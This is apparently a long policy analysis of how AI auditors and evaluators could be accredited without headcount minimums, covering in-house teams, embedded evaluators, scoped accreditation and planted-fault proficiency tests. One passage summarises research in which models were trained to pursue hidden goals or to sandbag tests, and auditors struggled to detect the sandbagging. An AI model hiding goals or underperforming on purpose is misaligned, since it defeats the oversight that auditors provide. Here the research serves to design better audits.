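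Student investigators checked 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) and found 18 published audit reports. The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law, which covers only tools that substantially replace human judgement and largely leaves employers to decide whether theirs do. Enforcement was also weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors found at least 17 possible problems at the same companies.

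Openness therefore did little for small auditors, because employers had little reason to buy audits. Someone applying the four steps to New York in 2023 would have found plenty of eligible auditors, but might have greatly overestimated demand by counting thousands of employers as buyers. This mistake is less likely in Illinois, because few developers pass its revenue threshold and their revenue is easy to check.

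Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed people who worked under the New York law for *Auditing Work* and found wide disagreement about who counted as a legitimate auditor. Auditors also struggled to get data from employers and vendors. Accreditation might have settled who was legitimate, but accredited auditors would still have needed the data, and a firm with 50 staff would have calculated the same ratios as a smaller one. Most of New York's quality problems came from what the law required auditors to measure and how seldom anyone checked whether employers had complied.

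## How the rules treat developers' in-house teams

Legislators who set a minimum size for auditors usually have outside firms in mind, but AI developers' in-house teams can meet it most easily. If one of Larkfield's clients had 60 people testing its own models, that team would pass a 50-person minimum that excludes METR, Apollo and Larkfield. It would also have more computing power and access than any of them, so a test based only on resources would rank it as the best auditor of its own employer.

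Independence rules exclude developers' in-house teams. Illinois requires auditors to be third parties with no financial interest in the developer, but in-house team members are paid by the developer and often own shares in it. If minimum-resource requirements also apply, accounting firms may be the only eligible auditors.

An example in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) shows why skill can't replace independence. In the 1980s, American Airlines' booking system, which other airlines also used, listed American's flights first even when they were longer or more expensive. The airline's president told Congress that this preference was the competitive reason for building the system, so an in-house auditor would have found the software working as intended.

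### How a minimum can move work in-house

Minimum requirements that apply only to outside auditors raise the price of an outside audit, so a developer that can choose may use its own team instead. Suppose Larkfield, an outside auditor, charges $1 million for an audit that the developer's team could do for $600,000, and an outside signature is worth $430,000 to the developer because customers trust it. The developer hires Larkfield because the signature is worth more than the extra $400,000. If accreditation then costs Larkfield $50,000 per audit and it raises its price by that much, the difference becomes $450,000 and the developer keeps the work in-house.

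Registration could have a similar effect. California's Government Operations Agency estimated that AB 1405 would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run, according to CalMatters. If 100 auditors covered all of it through equal fees, each would pay $50,000 to $100,000 a year. That would be an eighth to a quarter of Larkfield's $400,000 annual profit.

Whether a developer can do the audit work in-house depends on which law covers it. A developer covered only by California's or New York's frontier law can, because neither requires an independent audit, as Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) confirms. One covered by the Illinois law has to hire an outside auditor, whatever the price.

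Developers and outside evaluators also compete for the same few specialists. The high salaries METR advertises suggest what outside evaluators must pay to compete. In mid-2025, Mikita Balesni was at Apollo Research and Tomek Korbak was at the UK AI Security Institute, and in 2026 both worked at OpenAI. Two people don't show which way most staff move. But if a headcount rule forced Larkfield to hire, some recruits would probably come from developers' safety teams, and California would bar many of them from auditing their old employer's work for a year.

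### Whether AB 1405 covers internal audits

California's AB 1405 defines an AI auditor as a person or company that assesses an AI system or model "on behalf of a third party". The ban on unregistered work is broader. From 2029, "a person shall not offer, sell, or conduct a covered AI audit" without registering. The definition of a covered audit refers to the controls being assessed but not to who assesses them.

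If a developer asks its own staff whether its controls meet California law, then on a literal reading they are conducting a covered audit and must register. But the registration provisions apply to an "AI auditor", a term that implies work for a third party, and employees who check a model for their employer have no obvious third party. Even if the agency let them register, they would probably fail the independence standards, which rule out an employment relationship that could be expected to impair objectivity. The literal reading would therefore probably prohibit internal compliance audits altogether.

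The Legislature probably didn't intend the Act to cover developers' in-house teams. The Act requires the auditor to give a report to the "auditee", which assumes two separate parties. California also requires large frontier developers to comply with their own published safety frameworks, and they can hardly do so without checking their own controls.

The drafting history supports either reading. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis (2025), a 2025 version of the bill covered only audits that a state statute required "an independent third party auditor" to perform. The enacted definition omits those words. The Legislature may have dropped them to cover every compliance audit, or only to add audits that companies buy voluntarily from outside auditors.

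Official descriptions also differ. An Assembly analysis from August 2026 says the bill would require a registered auditor for "any audit conducted to assess compliance with state law", which is the widest reading. A press release quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection instead describes a registry for "independent, third-party AI auditors", and MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026) summarises Governor Newsom's signing statement in similar terms. None of these addresses internal audits directly, so a developer's lawyers could reasonably expect the rule to cover only third-party auditors but couldn't be sure of it.

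AB 1405 exempts any audit required by a law or regulation that was operative before it, but not audits required by later rules. According to PwC's *California makes waves*, the state's privacy regulations require some businesses to have a yearly cybersecurity audit, which an internal auditor may do if that person isn't responsible for the security programme. Those regulations came before AB 1405, so an internal cybersecurity audit that includes an AI system should remain lawful.

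The agency can settle the question before 2029 with a regulation stating that an audit by a developer's employees, for the developer's own use, is not a covered audit as long as the developer doesn't present it to customers or officials as independent. The regulation should also address subsidiaries, since a developer could set up a subsidiary to audit its parent and call the parent a third party.

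### How other fields accredit in-house bodies

Several product-safety systems let a manufacturer's own staff do official checks under certain conditions. EU product law calls a unit that does this an accredited in-house body. Under the EU's 2008 template for product legislation, the unit must be accredited, be a separate and identifiable part of the company, and work only for its parent. It may not take part in designing, making, selling or maintaining the products it checks. Laws based on the template may let it test particular features of a product in place of a notified body. When the procedure calls for an examination of the design, the manufacturer must still use a notified body.

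The 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 17020, the standard for inspection bodies, sorts them into three types by independence. A type A body has no part in making, selling or using what it inspects. A type B body is a separate unit of a company that makes, sells or uses the items, and it inspects only for that company. A type C body need not be a separate unit and may also serve outside customers, but the same person may not both design and inspect an item. All three types can be accredited. A statute should therefore specify the type, because one that asked only for "a body accredited to ISO/IEC 17020" could admit a developer's own unit.

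The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some aircraft makers' employees approve designs on its behalf, under an organization designation authorization. The company must give these employees enough authority and protect them from conflicting duties and interference. Boeing employees with this role had approved parts of the 737 MAX before two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Later inquiries reported that some of these employees had felt pressure from the company. In 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve the individuals who do this work at makers of large aircraft, and created penalties for interfering with it.

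American law requires children's products to be tested by an accredited laboratory, which the manufacturer may own if the laboratory is "firewalled". The Consumer Product Safety Commission must first find that testing there would protect consumers at least as well as testing at an independent laboratory. The laboratory must have procedures to protect its results from undue influence, to tell the commission immediately if the manufacturer tries to hide or influence them, and to let staff report pressure confidentially. Mattel, which had recalled millions of toys in 2007, was one of the first companies to have its laboratories accepted.

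Pressure from an employer can do more damage when the work requires more judgement. Measuring the lead in a toy's paint leaves little room for interpretation, and another laboratory can repeat the test. Approving a new flight-control system takes much more judgement. AI testing includes both kinds of work. Counting the hacking tasks a model completes is closer to measuring lead, while deciding whether that count is acceptable is closer to approving the flight-control system.

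### Internal audit at frontier developers

Listed companies and banks commonly have internal auditors, who check the company's controls and report to the board instead of to the managers they check. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) consider how an AI developer could set up such a team. They found little evidence that anyone currently checks whether developers follow their safety frameworks across the whole company, because outside evaluators mostly test particular models and safeguards.

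AI audits can be divided into three levels. Audits of the model give the most direct evidence of danger, but they cost the most and go out of date fastest. Audits of the surrounding systems, such as access controls, logging and the security of model weights, cost less and can use ordinary IT auditors. Audits of governance, such as who can stop a release, are the cheapest and stay valid longest. Since developers release a major model roughly every 110 days, a yearly outside audit would come after about three releases, while internal auditors could review each one.

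Gomez and colleagues favour a hybrid in which a chief audit executive on the developer's staff brings in outside specialists. Fully outsourcing the work would make it more independent but expose more confidential information. Larkfield could supply the cyber specialists, though California's rule against reviewing one's own work would probably prevent it from later serving as the independent auditor of the same controls.

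Reporting to the board helps only if the board can overrule the chief executive. Jonas Schuett warned that independence would be hard to preserve in fast-moving companies led by their founders. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to assign someone to give the board assurance about risk management, but lets them choose who does it.

The Business Software Alliance (2025) prefers companies' own impact assessments to outside audits. In its letter opposing an earlier version of AB 1405, it didn't ask for the assessors to be separate from the people who built the system, which the EU requires even of in-house bodies. A 2025 legislative analysis of the same bill concluded that internal audits alone were unlikely to be enough.

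### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer for weeks or months with nearly the same access as an employee, but is employed by someone else. This is meant to combine an insider's knowledge with an outsider's independence. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on how well the developer monitors its models, which an evaluator can't learn by querying a model. Apollo hopes to do this work, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but its argument about timing seems right.

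In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to host embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman soon promised the same. Later that month, large AI companies signed a voluntary White House accord to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

Anthropic's first choice was Accenture, with its AI business Faculty leading the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for the work and that the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer. Accenture is large enough to lose Anthropic as a client without much harm, but has other business to protect. Larkfield has nothing else to sell Anthropic, but would depend on the fee.

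In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its results. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio. Anthropic wants evaluators to have expertise in frontier models, hold no equity in the developer, and not depend on it financially or operationally, but it lists no minimum number of staff.

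Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* quotes people who said Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought considerable control over publication. Anthropic said this was not true of all its discussions. It told Reuters that evaluators it has already worked with control their methods, conclusions and what they publish, but that it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports from new firms. OpenAI said it does not seek approval of the full text, but redacts confidential information and lets evaluators say whether major redactions were made.

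Anthropic's distinction puts new entrants at a disadvantage whatever their size. If Larkfield were new to Anthropic, its report would need Anthropic's approval, while METR's would not. This requirement could also turn Larkfield's work into first-party assessment, since Anthropic would control the report. A law that accepts embedded evaluations as independent should therefore allow redactions only for listed reasons and bar developers from approving conclusions.

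Developers also discussed barring evaluators from working at two labs at once, to protect trade secrets. METR has 25 technical staff, enough for four teams of six, but a ban on whole organisations would limit it to one developer at a time. No such ban seems to be in force, since METR signed with OpenAI a month after starting at Anthropic, though there might be one on individuals. A ban on individuals would protect secrets with much less loss of capacity.

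Embedded evaluators also need employees who will talk to them. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them, Balesni and Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whoever is right, a rule could protect staff who answer an evaluator's questions through an agreed channel. The California and Illinois frontier AI laws already protect whistleblowers, as Cooley notes, but it is unclear whether those protections would cover an ordinary conversation about a test.

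The blogger thezvi praised OpenAI's choice of evaluators for its November agreements but said the agreements fell short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. OpenAI presented them as meeting the White House accord, which is weaker than that promise.

Apollo's project at OpenAI examines specific claims, an approach set out in Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The developer states why it believes a model is safe, and the evaluators try to verify or disprove those claims and report publicly. This keeps the work manageable for a small team. But a developer that chooses its own claims can leave out the weakest part of its case, so a regulator should set at least some of them.

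### Which tasks in-house teams could be accredited for

An in-house team can safely do work that follows a fixed procedure and that someone else can repeat, but it shouldn't make the final judgement on its employer.

| Task | Accredit an in-house team? | Reason or condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Running published capability tests | Yes | An outside auditor repeats a sample |
| Confirming that test machines can't reach the internet | Yes | The team keeps a signed record of each check |
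| Checking access logs and the security of model weights | Yes, as evidence for an outside auditor | The team must not run those systems |
| Looking for ways around safeguards | In part | Outsiders also try, and judge whether the fixes work |
| Judging whether a safety framework is adequate | No | There is no agreed standard, and the employer benefits from a favourable answer |
| Deciding whether a model's risk is acceptable | No, for any purpose that outsiders rely on | The same reasons apply |
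| Signing an audit that the law requires to be independent | No | The team cannot be independent |

The developer would still make its own risk assessments, which it needs to run the company. Anthropic proposed a similar division of work in June 2026, in which the developer would write a risk report and an independent evaluator would publish a review covering the report's evidence, its redactions and any disagreement about the level of risk.

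A minimum headcount would be pointless in an accreditation rule for in-house teams because large developers would always meet it. The rule should instead borrow from the older schemes and require the team to be a separate unit that reports to the board, works only for its parent and doesn't build the models it tests. Its members should be able to report pressure confidentially to the authority, which should approve the head of the unit and be told of any dismissal.

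The outside auditor also needs to repeat some of the in-house team's tests. If the team reports 200 results, ten of them false, an auditor that repeats 20 at random has about a two in three chance of catching at least one false result. The auditor should always repeat the tests that matter most, because a team under pressure is more likely to change those results.

This division could reduce the staff that an outside auditor needs. Suppose an accredited in-house team did 100 of the 300 person-days in Larkfield's audit, and Larkfield spent 20 person-days repeating a sample of that work. Larkfield would then have 220 person-days of work, which takes six people including the reviewer, instead of eight. If Larkfield found false results in the sample, it would have to do the in-house team's 100 person-days itself and would need eight people. Its contract should therefore give it more time, at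 the developer's expense, if the in-house work is unreliable.

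## Ways to test auditors without a size threshold

An authority that wants to keep out incompetent auditors can use measures other than a minimum size. It can require auditors to publish what they do, approve them for particular tasks, set conditions on each audit, or plant faults and check whether the auditors find them.

### Registration with disclosure

The lightest option is to let any auditor work once it has published enough for clients to judge it. California's register requires little more than a self-description and a written procedure, and nobody has used it yet. There is a much longer record for US credit rating agencies, which judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. They resemble AI auditors in that the company under review usually pays them.

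From 1975, US financial rules gave special weight to ratings from "nationally recognized" agencies, and staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) decided which agencies qualified. They looked at an agency's finances and at the size and quality of its staff, but mainly considered whether users of ratings already widely accepted it. This made it hard for new agencies to qualify, because they needed the status to build the reputation it required. Only five agencies held the status when Congress changed the law in 2006. The vetting also did not guarantee good work, since the three largest agencies gave top grades to many of the mortgage securities that collapsed in 2007 and 2008.

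The 2006 law replaced this system with registration. A rating agency files its methods and performance statistics and makes them public, along with its rating history. SEC staff examine every registered agency each year, but the law forbids the SEC from regulating the agencies' methods. SEC staff (2025) warn that registration is not a "seal of approval".

These examinations can still catch misconduct. In 2024 the staff found that a senior salesperson at one small agency had discussed with an analyst the need to act on numerous ratings. The agency denied that this was an attempt to influence the ratings, but issued a warning letter and tightened its controls. Examiners also check whether agencies follow their own published procedures. An authority for AI auditors could check for misconduct and compliance with published procedures now, before anyone agrees on how to test a model.

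The number of registered rating agencies rose quickly and has hardly changed since. The SEC's *NRSRO Orders and Notices*, a list of its decisions on rating agencies, shows that seven agencies registered in September 2007 and three more by June 2008, for a total of ten. Since then three have joined and two have left. The total was ten at the end of 2024 and eleven after the latest registration in January 2026.

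The three largest credit rating agencies, S&P, Moody's and Fitch, held 98.8 per cent of outstanding ratings in 2007 and 94.15 per cent at the end of 2023. Their share varies a great deal by type of borrower, according to SEC staff figures.

| What the agencies rate | Share of the three largest, end of 2023 | Largest other agency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Government securities | 98.9% | Kroll, 0.6% |
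| Financial institutions | 88.7% | DBRS, 5.9% |
| Corporate issuers | 86.4% | Egan-Jones, 6.7% |
| Asset-backed securities | 67.2% | DBRS, 22.9% |
| Insurance companies | 58.6% | A.M. Best, 33.4% |

Government securities make up more than three quarters of all ratings. Without them, the three largest agencies hold about 79 per cent of ratings. But two of the smaller agencies, A.M. Best and DBRS, already had official recognition before 2006. The agencies that gained recognition only through registration together hold about 2.4 per cent of all ratings.

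One reason is that private rules continued to favor the large agencies after the government had stopped doing so. According to an opinion article in Open Banker, the guidelines of mutual funds, pension plans and insurers routinely require a rating from S&P or Moody's, even if another agency has rated the bond. Something similar could happen to AI auditors if insurers or large customers accepted reports only from two or three familiar firms. A government can prevent this in its own contracts by accepting any registered auditor, but it has less control over private buyers.

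The law also kept some of the old entry test. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative Proceedings* (2026) explains that the SEC must refuse an applicant that lacks "adequate financial and managerial resources" to produce ratings with integrity. A rating agency that wants to add a type of rating must supply statements from at least two large investors who have used its ratings for the previous three years. A newcomer can issue unofficial ratings during that time, but it has to support itself on them.

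Another rule, which affects small agencies more directly, bars an agency from rating a client that provided 10 per cent or more of its revenue in the previous year. In March 2026 the SEC refused to exempt Egan-Jones, a small agency that had received an unusually large order from one client. Egan-Jones (2026) complained that a small firm's business is naturally more concentrated. The SEC had given temporary exemptions to two small agencies when they registered in 2008. Like the income caps discussed earlier, this rule works as a size threshold, and Larkfield couldn't audit any of its four clients under it.

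Small agencies have done better in private ratings, which go only to the borrower or to chosen investors. The SEC staff cite an estimate that small and medium agencies issue more than 80 per cent of the private ratings on insurers' investments. It is unclear whether they won this business by doing better work or by giving more generous ratings. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners published a study that found small agencies gave more generous ratings, but has since withdrawn it.

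Larkfield could register on its first day by publishing its methods, its past reports and the CVs of its nine technical staff. Registration would probably be enough for a bank that wants a chatbot tested, but it would do little for compulsory audits, where a developer that only wants a pass could use the register to find the most lenient auditor.

Published results are also less informative for AI auditors than for rating agencies. A borrower either defaults or doesn't, and a large agency has hundreds of thousands of ratings to compare with outcomes. Larkfield does four audits a year, and years might pass before a missed danger caused visible harm. The authority could ask auditors to publish results that appear sooner, such as how many serious faults they reported, how many of those the developer fixed, and how many others they missed that somebody else found within a year. Even with these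 results, it would take several years to tell Larkfield from a slightly worse firm.

### Accreditation by scope

Rating agencies also register separately for each of the five types of rating in the table, so the regulator can act on some types without closing the firm. In 2013 the SEC revoked Egan-Jones's registration for asset-backed and government securities, but the firm went on rating companies, insurers and financial institutions. Corso (2026) reports in *SEC Rejects Egan-Jones' Bid To Rate Gov't Securities, ABS* that the firm applied to get the two types back and that the SEC refused in August 2026 because the application contained inaccurate information. According to Egan-Jones (2026), the decision did not affect its other registrations.

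Accreditation can use the same division and test competence in each task. Larkfield would apply only for hacking tests. An assessor would read its past evaluations, watch its staff run one, and question them about their choices. Whether it employs a biologist would matter only if it wanted to test for biological dangers. A firm of 60 would face the same assessment and could also fail it.

Scopes can differ in depth as well as subject. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), based on how much confidence an audit provides. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about the properties of a particular system. At the higher levels, they rely less on the company's word and examine the whole company, including its decision-making and any models it uses only internally.

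| Level | What it involves | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice | Recommended now for frontier AI generally |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a broader look at company-wide risks | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken for granted than at AAL-2 | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

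The levels describe audits, so an accreditor would have to work out what an auditor must be able to do at each one. For AAL-2, it might ask the auditor to show that it can interview staff, compare their answers with internal records, and notice when a document is missing. It could hardly accredit anyone for AAL-4, because nobody yet knows how to do an AAL-4 audit. A statute requiring "the highest level of assurance" would therefore have the same problem as one citing an unwritten standard.

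Brundage and colleagues also sort risks into deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI. Combining these with the four levels would give 16 possible scopes, eight of which are feasible at present. But these categories are too broad for accreditation, because misuse includes both hacking and biological weapons. Larkfield's scope might instead read "AAL-1, tests of hacking ability", so a developer would know fairly precisely what it can buy.

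One proposal is for the people and organisations that evaluate AI to set up the accreditation programme themselves, and for governments to create a separate "auditor of auditors", a non-profit modelled on the PCAOB. The non-profit could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have the final say on its standards. Government approval would make it harder for the evaluators running the programme to keep competitors out, provided officials consulted firms outside it on proposed standards.

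The main danger of a narrow scope is what Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error, in which an auditor examines one component and draws conclusions about the whole. Suppose Larkfield finds that a model refuses to help hackers, and another firm finds that the developer controls access to its systems well. Both may be right, but the developer's staff might be using a version of the model that has no safeguards and that neither firm examined.

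Somebody therefore has to be responsible for the whole audit. A lead auditor could hold a separate accreditation for planning an audit, assigning its parts, and checking that the parts fit together, much as an IVO would under the FRONTIER Act. The lead would need people who understand each specialist's report well enough to question it, but it wouldn't need to run every test. A firm of twelve could lead a modest audit. It would probably struggle to lead a full model evaluation by several subcontractors, and the assessor should say so in the scope.

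Accreditation can also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues recommend that every audit finding state its assumptions and lapse automatically when those assumptions stop being true. Accreditations could work the same way. Larkfield's accreditation might depend on two named people who can design hacking tests, and lapse for new work if both left. It might also require a fresh assessment when models gain an ability that the firm's tests can't measure.

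Scope accreditation already exists for management-system audits and could soon extend to hacking tests, which have established methods that assessors can examine. It is less useful for judging whether a developer's safety framework is adequate, because two competent assessors could disagree about the right answer.

### Minimums attached to each engagement

Larkfield may be fit to run hacking tests in general and still run a bad one, for example because a client gives it only three days. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI addresses this by applying its requirements to each evaluation. The European Commission published the code in July 2025, and developers can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code's safety and security chapter covers the most capable models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, and Meta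 refused.

Under the chapter, developers must give evaluation teams enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests, with at least 20 working days as a guide for most risks and methods. By comparison, Irregular's usual turnaround for its hacking tests was 48 to 72 hours. The computing budget must be large enough for long, parallel and repeated runs, though the code specifies no amount. Teams must also have adequate staff and engineering support, partly to find software bugs that make a model look less capable than it is.

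The code sets no minimum team size. It requires a team to combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk it is testing. It suggests evidence such as a doctorate or published research on the risk, equivalent research or engineering experience, having designed a widely used evaluation, or three years of relevant work. Someone without a degree could qualify through any of the last three, so Larkfield could put forward a hacker with a good record but no degree.

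Developers must also bring in independent external evaluators, in addition to their own teams. An external evaluator is qualified if it meets three conditions:

- It has significant expertise in the risk, and skill and experience in evaluating models.
- It has appropriate information security.
- It has agreed to protect any confidential information it needs to see.

A two-person firm could meet all three. The code doesn't require accreditation either, so the developer initially decides whether an evaluator is good enough.

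A developer needs no external evaluator if the new model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as a model that has already gone through a full assessment. It also needs none if it looked early for a qualified evaluator, for instance through a public call open for 20 working days, and failed to appoint one. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

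The second exception is sensible in a small market, and Illinois has no equivalent for its compulsory audits. But a developer can cause the shortage itself by offering low fees or demanding control over what the evaluator publishes. Regulators could deal with this by requiring the developer to send them the terms of the call, the applicants' names, and its reason for rejecting each one. If a developer rejected Larkfield for being too small, the regulator would then see that the code doesn't allow that reason.

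The time guideline also affects small firms. In 20 working days, Larkfield's eight technical staff other than the reviewer can supply 128 person-days. Stein and colleagues estimate that a single threat might take 240, which would require 16 people including the reviewer. With 40 working days, it would require nine, which Larkfield has.

A 20-day minimum works well to protect evaluators from hurried clients, but it favours large firms if developers treat it as the standard deadline. A drafter could prevent this by requiring the developer to allow either the minimum period or the time the evaluator's team would need to complete an agreed number of person-days, whichever is longer.

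For compulsory audits, an authority could go further than the code and require a plan before work begins. The plan would list the people assigned, the days each will work, the access and computing the developer will provide, and the person-days for each task, using the staffing formula given earlier. A global accounting firm that assigned three recent graduates would fail this test even though it would meet a headcount rule. The authority could also compare plans to catch an auditor that had promised the same people to two clients at once.

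Time and computing are still inputs, though, so a team can follow its plan exactly and still run the wrong tests. The authority can detect this only with evidence about results, which a plan can't provide.

A minimum number of person-days per engagement currently suits governance and cybersecurity audits better than full model evaluations, because published estimates of the person-days needed vary much less for those audits. An authority could set a minimum within that range and correct it later. For model evaluations, it would do better to require a minimum number of attempts at each dangerous task.

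### Proficiency tests with planted faults

In a proficiency test, an authority gives the auditor material with known faults and counts how many the auditor finds. American medical laboratories have been tested in a similar way for decades. For most of the tests the system covers, a laboratory receives five samples three times a year and must get at least four right. If it fails two rounds in a row, or two out of three, it can lose the right to do that test. The pass mark is the same for a large hospital and a small clinic.

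The laboratory rules also guard against cheating. The staff who normally do the work must test the samples, and a laboratory that sends its samples elsewhere for testing can lose its certificate. A large AI audit firm would similarly be tempted to enter its five best people and send others to clients, so the authority should draw the team at random from those who worked on audits in the past year.

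To test an auditor, the authority could create the records of a fictional developer and hide faults in them. A log of training runs might not match the published total, an employee who left in March might still have access to the model weights in June, or a release might lack a required signature. To test an evaluator, the authority could supply a test environment that is secretly connected to the internet, or a scoring program that counts a model's refusal to do a task as inability to do it.

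Suppose the authority plants ten faults and sets a pass mark of eight. If an auditor finds each fault with probability *p*, independently of the others, its chance of passing is

45 × *p*⁸ × (1 − *p*)² + 10 × *p*⁹ × (1 − *p*) + *p*¹⁰

An auditor that finds 90 per cent of faults passes with probability 0.194 + 0.387 + 0.349, or about 93 per cent. The three terms are the chances of finding exactly eight, exactly nine and all ten faults. An auditor that finds 60 per cent passes about 17 per cent of the time. The table also includes two auditors with detection rates between these, and a longer test with 30 faults and a pass mark of 24.

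| Share of faults the auditor finds | Chance of passing, 8 of 10 | Chance of passing, 24 of 30 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 93% | 97% |
| 80% | 68% | 61% |
| 70% | 38% | 16% |
| 60% | 17% | 2% |

The short test separates very good auditors from poor ones fairly well. It works badly for those in between, because an auditor that finds 70 per cent of faults still passes more than a third of the time. The longer test is much better at excluding weak auditors, but it takes more work to write and to sit. The authority learns little from either test about an auditor close to the pass mark.

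Retake rules also affect how often weak auditors pass. If an auditor has three attempts and needs to pass only once, one that finds 60 per cent of faults will pass 42 per cent of the time. If it must pass two of three rounds, its chance falls to about 7 per cent, while an auditor that finds 90 per cent of faults still passes 99 per cent of the time. Requiring two passes in three is therefore much safer than requiring only one, and it still protects good auditors from one unlucky round.

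If a test counts only the faults found, an auditor can score well by reporting everything as a fault. The authority should include plenty of sound records, deduct marks for false alarms, and give more weight to serious faults. In the ten-slide American test for people who examine cervical smears, calling a cancerous slide normal is enough to fail. An AI auditor that found eight minor errors but missed the open internet connection should fail as well.

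Auditors usually know when they are being tested and will probably take more care than usual. In the 1980s the US Centers for Disease Control sent disguised samples to 13 drug-testing laboratories through the clinics they served. Many laboratories missed a large share of the drugs, and the evidence suggested that they took more care with samples they knew to be tests. To test an AI auditor blind, the authority would need the developer's help to place false records among real ones. The developer might warn the auditor, and a false record left behind could mislead the developer's staff. The authority would need a list of every false record and should remove them all as soon as the audit ends.

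Researchers have run small experiments of this kind on AI models. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams who didn't know the goal to investigate it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the goal, and the fourth, which could only query the model, did not. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues trained some models to underperform deliberately on tests, and the team looking for them could not reliably tell them from honest ones.

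These experiments tested research teams and methods, and none was used to decide whether a firm could work as an auditor. They show that a realistic fault can be planted in a model, and that an auditor's score depends on what it is allowed to see. A proficiency test must therefore give every firm the same access, preferably the access it would have in a real audit. The second experiment raises a harder problem. If even skilled people can't find a fault, a test that includes it would fail everyone, and a test that leaves it out would pass auditors who couldn't detect it.

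Larkfield could take a test limited to its scope, containing ten faults in hacking tests and their records. If each round took four people five days, three rounds a year would take 60 person-days, or about 3.5 per cent of the 1,728 its technical staff can supply. A firm with 60 technical staff would use about 0.5 per cent of its staff time. This puts Larkfield at a disadvantage, but it could pass with its current staff.

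Planted faults work best for errors in records, security settings and the running of tests, where the authority can be sure of the right answer. They are a poor test of judgement about whether a risk is acceptable. The authority would also have to create new faults for every round, because specialists move between firms and would remember the old ones.

It would be sensible to run the first year of tests without penalties and record each firm's size beside its score. The result would be rough because there are only a handful of specialist auditors. Still, if firms with 60 staff found no more faults than firms with 12, a legislature would have little reason to adopt a headcount rule. If the larger firms found many more, supporters of the rule would have better evidence than they have now.

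## Ways to help small auditors meet the standard

A government can make its standard cheaper to meet without lowering it. A small auditor such as Larkfield might pass every test of skill and still lack the money for a secure room or a year without clients. An auditor may go easy on whoever funds it, so the source of the money matters as much as the amount.

### Shared facilities and public computing

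Few auditors need a secure room or an isolated test network every day, so several could share one. American statistical agencies already run about 30 shared secure rooms, mostly at universities, where vetted researchers work with confidential census records and officials check the results before anything leaves. The host institutions pay much of the cost.

Suppose a similar centre for AI auditors cost $1.2 million a year, an invented figure. Larkfield would spend 30 per cent of its income if it paid for the centre alone, but less than 4 per cent if eight firms split the cost equally. A university or public laboratory would be the best host, because a developer hosting the centre could watch the tests, and a large rival hosting it could learn Larkfield's methods.

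Sharing also spreads mistakes. The faults in Irregular's tests affected models from four developers because all four used Irregular. A shared centre with an open internet connection would expose every tenant, so it needs stricter checks than one auditor's test machines.

NTIA recommended in 2024 that the federal government supply independent auditors with datasets and computing power, help them get access to AI systems, and fund education, research and prizes. The US National Science Foundation had just begun a pilot that gives researchers free computing, some of it donated by technology companies. But donated computing could make an auditor dependent on a client if the donor is an AI developer.

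Auditors can't run a closed model on public machines, so public computing helps mainly with preparation. Stein and colleagues advise auditors to develop their methods on open models, whose weights anyone can download, before applying them to closed ones. Larkfield could debug a hacking test this way before using it on a client's model. If it had only 20 working days with that model, saving three would help a lot.

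### Provisional accreditation

A new firm may need audit experience to get accredited but be unable to sell audits without accreditation. An authority can solve this by letting the firm work under supervision for a limited time. In the United States, a new medical laboratory can test on a registration certificate for up to two years while it waits for an inspection. The Defense Department's scheme for checking contractors' cybersecurity gives assessment firms 27 months after authorisation to get ISO/IEC 17020 accreditation, but they must pass a check of their own security before they start.

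An AI rule could copy that order. Larkfield's security has to be sound from the first day, because nobody can undo a leak, but evidence of its judgement could build up over its first few audits.

The supervisor would read the audit plan, watch some of the tests and countersign the report. If supervision took 30 days per audit, it would cost about $100,000 at Larkfield's rates, which is the firm's whole profit on an audit. The authority should therefore pay for supervision, at least at first. It should also choose supervisors who don't compete with the newcomer, since a rival would have a reason to fail it.

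Supervision also takes time from people who are in short supply. Overseeing two audits at each of five new firms would take 300 person-days, as many as one full audit. That seems worthwhile if each new firm could then do several audits a year.

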